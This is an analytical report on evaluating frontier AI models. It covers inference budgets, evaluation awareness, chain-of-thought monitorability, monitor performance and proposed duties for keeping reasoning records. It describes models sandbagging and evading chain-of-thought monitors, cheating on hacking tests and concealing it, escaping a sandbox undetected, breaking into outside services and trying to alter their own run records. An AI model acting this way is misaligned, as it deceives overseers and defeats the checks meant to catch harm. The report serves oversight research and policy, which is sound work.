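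Few evaluations come near that number of attempts. OpenAI reports results after one attempt and after four for one of its reverse engineering tests, in which a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and Sol solved 68.7%. The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on ten long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. A framework for assessing what a model can do should use the number of scenarios solved at least once.

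### What the rules say about elicitation

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explicitly calls for risk assessments to include "computing resources available at inference time". An appendix on evaluations gives the detailed rules, which the Future of Life Institute summarises in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects customers to use the model. Examples include adjusting test-time (inference-time) compute, along with tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and prompts.

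This standard doesn't set a fixed number of tokens, attempts or dollars. A fixed number would have quickly become outdated because the cost of inference is falling so fast. Matching the test to the attacker also makes sense, since a criminal group and an intelligence service can afford very different amounts of compute. But the standard leaves the most important choice, which attacker to assume, to the developer. Two companies could follow it in good faith and test with budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred.

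According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also commits signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate time and compute budgets, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Without such a rule, an outside evaluator's own budget and the developer's rate limits restrict how well it can test a model.

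Developers' practices vary more. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers report about elicitation. Its examples of adjusted test-time compute include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's card for Astra shows how success changes with the number of tokens for one set of hacking tasks and describes a browser test that ran for more than a day, but many of its biology results are single scores.

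Under its framework, OpenAI avoids part of the difficulty by acting before it is sure. Astra scored above the company's marker on three of four tests of help for novices in biology, so OpenAI treats the model as "High" in that field as a precaution, although two of those tests may no longer distinguish between strong models. This decision does not depend on the first premise, because nobody is claiming that the model is incapable. The premise does matter for the next level, "Critical". OpenAI concluded that Astra is not at that level in biology because the model stayed below the markers on four tests of biological design. It scored 0.40 against a marker of 0.60 on a test of predicting how changes affect a human protein, and the helpful-only version scored 0.45 against 0.75 on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells.

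Gaps of that size give some protection against weak elicitation. They would be more convincing if OpenAI also showed how the scores change with budget, because a score of 0.40 is less reassuring if it is still rising. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, notes that the Code requires developers to include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for the limits of their assessments. A margin measured in test scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much a tenfold budget adds to the score.

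### The cost of testing at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi calls the underlying problem "evaluation staleness" and proposes multi-budget tests to address it. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget the deployed model can use, and compare the results across budgets. His example is a cybersecurity agent that scores below the danger threshold at a standard budget. Once deployed with web access and tools for running code, it maps a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published flaws, none of which the original test measured.

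Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that finding out what a model can do now takes a lot of compute and time, which is the obvious objection to such testing. The version of the Code it quotes also has developers assess risks repeatedly during training, for example at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. Running such demanding tests at every milestone would multiply the compute and time needed.

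Testing at several budgets can take only slightly more compute than testing at the highest one alone. Runs at 1, 10 and 100 times the normal budget use 111 times that budget in total, and the largest run accounts for 100 of that. Often one long run is enough, because the evaluator can check the record for how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. OpenAI's chart of hacking success against output tokens already uses this method. It is less reliable if the model has information about its limit, since it may plan differently for a short run. Epoch AI's agent, for example, has a tool that reports how much time and money it has left.

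Evaluators can also start at a low level of reasoning and stop once a model succeeds. On one of OpenAI's exploit benchmarks, Astra achieved the full score at the lowest level, so more reasoning could not raise it. Only models that keep failing the test tasks need the expensive runs, and those are the models the developer wants to claim are safe. It seems fair that the developer should pay to support that claim. A developer who finds the cost too high can apply the safeguards instead.

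Staff and time are harder to find than compute. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with Astra. In its early account, AISI set out three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, more careful work that takes one to two weeks, and full studies with experts or human participants that take several weeks. Concerning results at one tier trigger the next. This saves effort, but AISI acknowledged that a quick test with weak elicitation can miss a danger and end the process at the first tier.

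A more basic difficulty is deciding what the largest budget is, since per-call limits do not cap a customer's total and open-weight models have no such limits. Prices are also falling. At the rates Ruiloba Portilla estimated, in about six to eight months a budget ten times as large would cost what today's budget costs now. Part of that fall comes from newer models, which will have their own tests, but if a developer tests only at the current maximum, the results will apply only for a short period.

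Multi-budget tests are therefore worth their cost for cyberattacks and for long tasks that an agent carries out alone, where programs can check success and an attacker benefits from extra attempts. In biology, where an attacker often cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one, money may be better spent on trials with people. In either field, evaluators should publish the success rate at each budget, not only the highest rate. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, they have no basis for concluding that the model cannot do the task.

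### When a model notices the test

The second premise, that the model behaves in testing as it would in use, fails in two ways. One is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The other is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, and a model that follows an instruction to underperform is sandbagging whether or not it thinks about tests.

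If a model is aware of being tested, that alone does little harm to a test of what it can do. A model that recognises a virology exam and still answers as well as it can gets a valid score. But the same awareness can distort a test of what a model would choose to do, such as whether it would attack a system outside its task. OpenAI points out that good behaviour under test may not reflect a model's real tendencies, and that careless behaviour may come from a mistaken belief that nothing in the environment is real.

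It has become common for models to express awareness that they are being evaluated. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run at OpenAI. Apollo Research later tested Astra at a high level of reasoning and found that it expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level.

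In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the highest figure cited here. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

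These percentages do not form a single trend because they come from different models in different tests, and an artificial-looking test will provoke more suspicion than a realistic one. They also measure different things, since a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. Still, they show that evaluators can no longer assume that models usually don't suspect a test.

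### Does reasoning cause the awareness?

Nearly all these figures come from chains of thought, so they count only the suspicions a model writes down. They therefore cannot show whether reasoning causes the awareness or only makes it visible.

Apollo Research came closest to a direct comparison by testing the same model, Astra, with different amounts of thinking. The rate rose from 41.1% to 50.6% at the highest level of reasoning. The rise fits both explanations, because a model that thinks for longer may discover more clues, but a longer text also has more room for a remark about them. The rise in OpenAI's training run is ambiguous for the same reason if the chains of thought grew longer during training, as they did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

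A comparison between Astra and Sol is more useful. OpenAI had both models continue the same set of past coding tasks, and Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra generally wrote shorter chains of thought than Sol at the same setting. If this was also true of the coding tasks, longer reasoning cannot explain Astra's higher rate, and something in its training or ability probably does. This does not show that Astra needs to reason to suspect a test.

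A better experiment would measure behaviour by running one model on pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look, both with and without reasoning. If the model behaved better on the artificial-looking tasks even without reasoning, the effect would not depend on reasoning. If the difference appeared only with reasoning, the written steps would be helping to cause it.

How evaluators should test depends on whether thinking creates a model's awareness of being tested or only reveals it. To satisfy the first premise, they should let the model think for as long as possible, but if thinking creates awareness, this makes the second premise less likely to hold. Evaluators can avoid this conflict by running separate tests, with the largest thinking budget to measure what the model can do and customers' normal settings to measure how it tends to behave. If thinking only reveals awareness,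 short runs hide a suspicion that still influences the model.

### More realistic tests, and what they leave open

Evaluators have mostly responded by making tests look more like ordinary work. To compare Astra and Sol, OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had the new model write that turn and used another model to simulate the tools. A judge then compared the result with the original and picked Astra's version as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect simulation. Awareness of being tested was still more common in the simulated conversations than in the originals, where the rate was 0.76%, although the originals came from a mixture of models.

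In this simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, but the check cannot remove cases in which a model suspected this without writing it.

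Another of OpenAI's results is easier to dispute. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a second, forbidden way to get the answer in the surrounding software. At the highest reasoning level, Sol attacked this decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, argues that evaluation awareness undermines this evidence. OpenAI's analysis partly supports this argument, because Astra often reasoned about whether the task was impossible on purpose. That suspicion gives a model a reason to be careful, which it might not have elsewhere. OpenAI writes that the absence of attacks does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in practice.

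AISI ran into the opposite problem. It gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated every tool. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it knows the environment is simulated.

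AISI gives a good reason not to rely on that explanation. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their task. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a test is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real environment for a test.

Even a realistic test can't show whether a model would do a task honestly if the model refuses to do it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four leading models in a simulated AI company as coding assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no cases, but two Claude models often refused to engage with the work.

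Some evaluators now discount their own results when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured in Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often recognised the test and the evaluators had little time. It also argues that evaluation awareness, if left unaddressed, could undermine the assessments that the AI Act requires. It wants evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings so that they can look for signs of recognition there and depend less on what the model writes.

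Sandbagging is harder to detect than awareness because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's 2025 findings, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so unprompted. OpenAI measured how well its monitors would catch sandbagging. Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate wrong answers.

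OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test measured whether Astra could sandbag when instructed to, and does not show that it does so in ordinary evaluations. But the result removes a common reason for trusting a low score, that someone would have noticed if the model had not been trying. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers can recover abilities it is withholding, even if no one can tell that it is sandbagging. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards would not by itself prove that the first one was deliberate.

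## Written reasoning as evidence of what a model is doing

Evaluators know about most of the suspicions described above only because models wrote them down. Companies use the same kind of text to supervise models as they work, and investigators use it after something goes wrong. Its value as evidence depends on three properties that are easy to confuse: faithfulness, monitorability and controllability.

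### Faithful, monitorable, controllable

Suppose a company asks an agent to explain why two of its accounts don't match. A note in one of the files gives a figure for the difference. The agent uses that figure, then writes a chain of thought that seems to derive it from the accounts and never mentions the note. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states the factors that produced the answer, so this one is unfaithful.

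Suppose the same agent tries to cover up a missing sum by changing forty entries so that every monthly total still balances. It may never write down why it is doing this. But if it needs to write down intermediate results to work out forty interlocking changes, its text will include running totals, and an overseer who reads them can see that it is altering the books. The agent is unfaithful about its motive but still monitorable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The chain of thought is part of that evidence.

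Controllability is a model's ability to change the content of its chain of thought when instructed to. If the company tells the agent to leave all amounts out of its chain of thought, and the agent complies and still balances the books, its controllability is high. This means the agent could hide something from its chain of thought, but not that it is doing so.

A chain of thought can also be faithful but hard to monitor, for example if it records every step in a shorthand that nobody else can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can give these scores, so the method is easy to apply. But a text can score well on both and still leave out what decided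 the answer, as the agent's explanation of the accounts does.

### Why hard tasks should leave a written trace

The main argument for relying on chains of thought comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by 41 researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations. The argument starts from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer is a stack of layers. While the model computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to the first layer only through a token that the model writes and then takes as input for computing the next token.

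A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out roughly 100 dependent steps before it has to write something. This limits the length of a chain of steps, not the total amount of work, because each layer can do many operations in parallel. The model can check a thousand names against a list largely in parallel, but it would have to write down intermediate results to follow a thousand instructions that each depend on the result of the last.

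Korbak and colleagues add that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself off its developer's servers, probably require long planning, and that models tend to use words in their usual meanings because they learn from human text. A model attempting such a harm would then have to write down part of its reasoning, in a form that people can understand by default.

Training also helps explain why a model's written reasoning is sometimes so candid. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model is under no direct pressure to make its reasoning look good. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

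But such remarks may just be a habit. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to think out loud, because of the limit on steps, and tending to do so even when the task doesn't require it. They do not know how much the success of monitoring so far depends on each. This matters because a model can lose a habit, or drop it when it has a reason to, while the limit on steps applies whatever the model is trying to do.

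The argument from necessity can fail in several ways, most of which the paper lists. Some harm doesn't require long reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a company's database might delete it with one command. Even in a long task, the incriminating reasoning may be short. A model could decide to sabotage a program without writing that down, while its text contains only ordinary technical work. The written reasoning may also stop meaning what it seems to mean, because more reinforcement learning moves a model further from the human text it learned from.

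Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence, most directly through feedback on its content, which the Second Key Update warns about. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't completely remove this danger, because the same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer. New designs could also let a model reason for longer without writing, and models that can do more in each round of computation have less need to write. Korbak and colleagues call monitorability "fragile" for these reasons and urge developers to keep measuring it.

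Agents can put intermediate results in tool calls and files instead of the chain of thought. So the argument supports at most the claim that long reasoning appears somewhere in the record, which favours monitors that read the whole record.

### What tests of faithfulness measure

The experiments best known in 2025 mostly tested faithfulness. In the usual design, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In another design, they alter the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text. Korbak et al. cite work from that year by Chen et al., Arcuschin et al. and Lindsey et al. as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete records of how models reach their answers.

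Such experiments typically use simple questions and do not separate whether a model needs to write out its reasoning from whether it tends to. A model that can answer immediately loses nothing by leaving out the hint. The omission shows that the model does not reliably disclose what influenced it, which is a good reason not to treat the text as a faithful account. But it is weak evidence about whether the model could carry out a long plan without writing it down.

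OpenAI now includes hints in its regular monitoring tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often than Sol's did. In this case the answers revealed more about what influenced the model than the reasoning did, which is a good reason to let a monitor read both.

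Unfaithful text is also a problem in tasks closer to real work. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes hacking tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, and they often wrote nothing about it in their chains of thought. Some barely reasoned in writing about the step that AISI flagged. Others considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then cheated anyway, and a monitor could have used that text to step in. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

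### How well models control what they write

Low controllability used to be a reason for trusting chains of thought. If a model cannot shape its chain of thought when a user asks it to, it is unlikely to be able to do so to mislead an overseer. OpenAI measures this ability with CoT-Control, a 2026 suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters.

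Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compares models on chains of similar length. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens from the same three question-answering benchmarks, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra led on each benchmark and for all eight types of instruction. Astra tends to write less than Sol, so its chains of a given length may belong to harder questions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

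In AISI's own pre-release test, Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both rates are much higher than OpenAI's, and the two sets of figures should not be mixed, but both tests rank the models in the same order. Both organisations also found that control weakens as the reasoning gets longer. According to 凤凰网, AISI's December 2026 report found that even recent models have trouble leaving out specified content when the text runs to tens of thousands of words. All these models had been given explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often a model controls its reasoning without being told to.

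In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 and Astra were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing whether to obey and then broke the rule, while Astra complied from the first word. In another example, Astra was told not to think about a trivia question in its chain of thought. It described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and then answered the question correctly.

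A model can write about a desk and still find the answer only if it doesn't need the text to do so. Part of the rise in the score may therefore be because Astra can now answer the questions without written steps, rather than because it has become skilled at disguising steps it needs. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together.

Another OpenAI test separates them better. The company gave Astra and Sol ordinary programming tasks, each paired with a mathematics problem to solve in secret. It chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that the model would have to write to solve them. Neither model solved any of these problems without a monitor detecting it. This is the best evidence so far that the argument of Korbak and colleagues still holds for a recent model. But OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and in ordinary use the kind of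 wrongdoing is not known in advance.

OpenAI is still investigating why controllability has risen. In Astra, unlike in earlier models, it rose particularly during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chains of thought. If that is right, a developer can avoid such pressure, the best-known training mistake, and still produce a model whose written reasoning is less trustworthy.

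### Solving problems without written steps

The necessity argument gets weaker as models do more reasoning before they write anything. AISI measures this by having models answer mathematics competition problems immediately. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is the time a strong student would need for problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. The time horizon measures how hard the problems are, not how long the model computes.

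In September 2026, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. According to 凤凰网, the December report by Taylor and colleagues gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it. Both pairs of figures show an increase of roughly seven- to ninefold. AISI warned in September that its estimate might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training.

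An independent estimate makes it less likely that memory explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, reports results on a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and chains of look-ups in which each result determines the next. Astra scored close to the maximum, so its horizon is hard to estimate precisely. The post gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

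A 40-minute horizon in mathematics does not mean that Astra can silently plan an attack that would take a person 40 minutes. A competition problem comes with all the necessary information and has one correct answer, whereas someone planning sabotage has to find out how a system works and react to surprises. An agent that has to inspect files or try commands will also leave those actions in the record.

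OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. This is only partly reassuring, because Astra often writes a very short chain of thought, or none, even when reasoning is available. In OpenAI's tests at medium effort, it did so notably more often than Sol.

The jump in capability matters most to anyone who wants to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, on written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that models would have to keep producing text that monitors can use, and that developers would have to establish that the models cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. It was easier to believe that models met the second requirement when they could solve only problems that take a student a few minutes. A developer would now have to test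 for dangerous abilities with reasoning switched off, rather than infer from the model's design that those abilities depend on written steps.

### Recurrent depth

One way to do more before writing is recurrent depth, in which a model repeats part of its computation before each token. An ordinary Transformer sends information through its layers once per token. A model with recurrent depth feeds the output of later layers back into earlier ones and runs those layers again. If a model has 100 layers and runs 60 of them four times, information passes through

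40 + 4 × 60 = 280 layers

before the next token appears. The number of parameters stays the same, but each token takes more compute, so counting tokens would underestimate how much inference the model has used.

This design removes the bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on, because information can return to earlier layers without passing through text. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which nobody can read as they read words. If the model repeats the layers only a fixed number of times per token, longer reasoning would still have to pass through text, though in this example only about a third as often.

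Whether Astra uses recurrent depth is disputed. Galetti (2026) writes in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* that OpenAI appears to be supporting an architecture for Astra that loops an interim result back through the Transformer several times before each token. His article is an opinion piece, and he presents his account of the company's motives as partly speculative. OpenAI published a post the day The Information, a technology news site, reported on the matter. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes, and calls vague, a passage in which the company promised additional monitoring of chains of thought.

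OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models and can do far more without written steps. OpenAI also writes that it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are not "differentially due to any architectural changes". This statement neither confirms nor rules out recurrent depth, and it covers only controllability, whereas recurrent depth would most directly affect what a model can do without written steps.

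The test results are consistent with the reports but don't prove them. In the independent estimate, Astra's scores were much higher on tasks that need many steps in a row, which is where extra depth should help, but more layers or better training could produce the same pattern. The cause doesn't change what a monitor can see today, but it affects what to expect next. A developer could reverse a design choice that caused the jump, but would find it much harder to give up training that also makes models better at everything else.

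### What monitors still catch

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the model. In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads a record of Astra's work and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer or whether Astra cheated on a programming task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score combines two rates:

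score = share of real cases it catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But they did worse on average with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, even when they could also see the actions. Most of this gap was because Astra writes less and leaves out evidence the monitor needs. The gap mostly disappeared when both models wrote long chains of thought, but it remained in two sets of tests.

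Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this is real progress, such as the answers that acknowledged a patient's opinion, but in one test the monitor did better only because Astra hid a violation less skilfully than Sol did.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave, and in some tests to avoid detection as well.

| Task given to Astra | Monitor reading only the chain of thought | Monitor reading actions as well |
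|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system, with no mention of a monitor | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| Attack the decoy, knowing that a monitor reads the chain of thought | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
| Secretly sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost nothing |
| Secretly give wrong answers about dangerous knowledge | Caught fewer than 11% | Caught close to none |

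The second row is the most worrying, because nobody had told Astra to hide anything. It wrote much less once it knew about the monitor, and some of its successful attacks contained no chain of thought. However, OpenAI had to instruct it to attack the decoy, because Astra rarely does so by itself.

The third row is more reassuring, but the test used a purpose-built monitor and OpenAI cared little about false alarms. In ordinary use, a company must also decide which alarms are urgent. OpenAI's production system did not always give Astra's sabotage the highest priority level, which pages its security team.

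In the last row, from the sandbagging test described earlier, reading the actions hardly helps, because wrong answers look more innocent than an attack on a server. The monitor in the right-hand column was also general, the first layer of OpenAI's production system, while the other looked specifically for sandbagging. The chain of thought is most valuable where the actions look innocent, so losing the ability to monitor it does the most damage in those cases.

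Monitors that read only actions can also miss misbehavior. According to 凤凰网, AISI's December report covers tests of whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach and do. With the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The newest model in the report, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

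Outside evaluators may see only a summary of a model's reasoning. When AISI tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. The raw reasoning was generally understandable, but it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI expects some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with more context.

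### How fast oversight is weakening

In May 2026 most of these results did not yet exist. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), AISI's earlier report on the subject, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-profit organisations. It considered three tasks: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. Taylor and colleagues expected the foundations of all three to erode unless someone intervened. Taylor personally thought at the time that oversight was "not great, not terrible", and that models that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught, for example by monitoring their chains of thought.

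Developers' own results also show the decline in monitorability that AISI reported in December. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical forum post, argues that the results invalidate some of OpenAI's other findings about Astra, though not those based on behaviour. It also predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI gives it. The first claim is right where OpenAI uses the written reasoning to judge whether Astra suspected a test, because the absence of any remark about a test is weaker evidence when a model leaves more out. The prediction is based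 on one large drop between two models, which is limited evidence, although models are also becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning, which supports the prediction.

OpenAI's own forecast is not much more optimistic. It writes that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, but the critic sees no promising replacement yet.

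### Evidence after an incident

Written reasoning has already helped to explain an attack, although nobody used it to stop the attack in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Galetti, OpenAI did not discover the attack itself. Hugging Face announced that unknown attackers had broken in, and only an inspection of the agents' chains of thought established that OpenAI's models were responsible.

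Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the agents left traces of deception in their notes, including plans to manipulate evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three outside investigators, says there was so much material that they needed AI to read it. Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring-systems company, calls such reasoning the most reliable sign of a problem and compares it to malware that announces that it is malware. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but ordinary hacking cases rarely leave records of intent.

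The technology blogger Simon Willison prefers the logs. He warns that a model may suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it, and says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its network carefully enough. A log kept outside the agent's reach doesn't depend on what the agent writes. It shows which systems the agent contacted, but often not why. Investigators need both the logs and the written reasoning, and the logs become more important as the reasoning becomes less complete.

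Astra provides similar evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. These incidents are more realistic than tests in which a developer orders a model to misbehave, but they are a biased sample because an agent that left no trace in its reasoning or actions would have been missed.

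## Duties to keep reasoning readable and to report its loss

Investigators can use a model's reasoning only if the model wrote it down, the company stored it, and someone outside the company is allowed to read it. Four duties on companies could secure this: to store the reasoning, show it to auditors, report when a model becomes harder to monitor, and avoid training methods and designs that have this effect. A company can meet one duty and neglect the rest, for example by storing every chain of thought for ten years while training its next model to leave out whatever looks bad.

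Most of these duties exist only as recommendations. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 mentions chains of thought. The European Code of Practice does, but it is voluntary. The main recommendations come from the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, from AISI and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that wants common standards for measuring monitorability.

| Duty | Who requires it | Who recommends it | What happens on breach |
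|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the text | No law by name; the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems come closest | AISI's planned standards on monitoring may cover it | Nothing specific to reasoning text |
| Show it to auditors | The EU Code, in part, for companies that signed it | Apollo Research, through evaluators who work inside the developer | A fine if the developer refuses a formal request under the AI Act |
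| Report a decline | The EU Code, in the Model Report | Korbak and colleagues, in system cards | A fine or restrictions if the omission also breaches the AI Act |
| Avoid causing a decline | No law; OpenAI has its own rule against grading chains of thought | Korbak and colleagues, as one consideration among several | Criticism, and in California a penalty if the company put the rule in its published framework |

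### Keeping the text

Storing the reasoning is cheap. A service that gives 100 million answers a day, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each, produces 10¹² tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is four terabytes a day, which fits on one hard drive.

From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not specify whether an event includes the reasoning that led to it. For general-purpose models, signatories of the EU Code must keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for years, but this documentation is not a record of what the model wrote for each user.

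Retention periods matter because attacks can stay hidden for a long time. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) report that independent researchers only recently discovered an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May. By November, when the article appeared, abuse logs would have been deleted under both OpenAI's default retention period of 30 days and Google's of up to 90. OpenAI may well keep records of its own agents longer than it keeps customers' conversations, but no rule requires it to.

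Retaining logs for a long time raises serious privacy concerns for customers, but much weaker ones for agents that a developer runs on its own work. A logging duty could therefore start with those agents and with others that can act on outside systems. It would also have to protect the logs from tampering, since OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, and a company under investigation might be tempted to do the same. One remedy is to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with a third party. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's content, but if anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

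### Showing it to auditors

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it decided to show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Korbak and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation on whether users should see the raw text. Users who could read it might notice problems and report them. But a company that expects the public to read it has a reason to train the model to write text that looks safe, to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and this training could make the text useless for finding problems.

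Auditors who read the text in confidence create less of this pressure. The EU Code generally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators and give the AI Office random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A signatory could still dispute whether an "output" includes the reasoning before it. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

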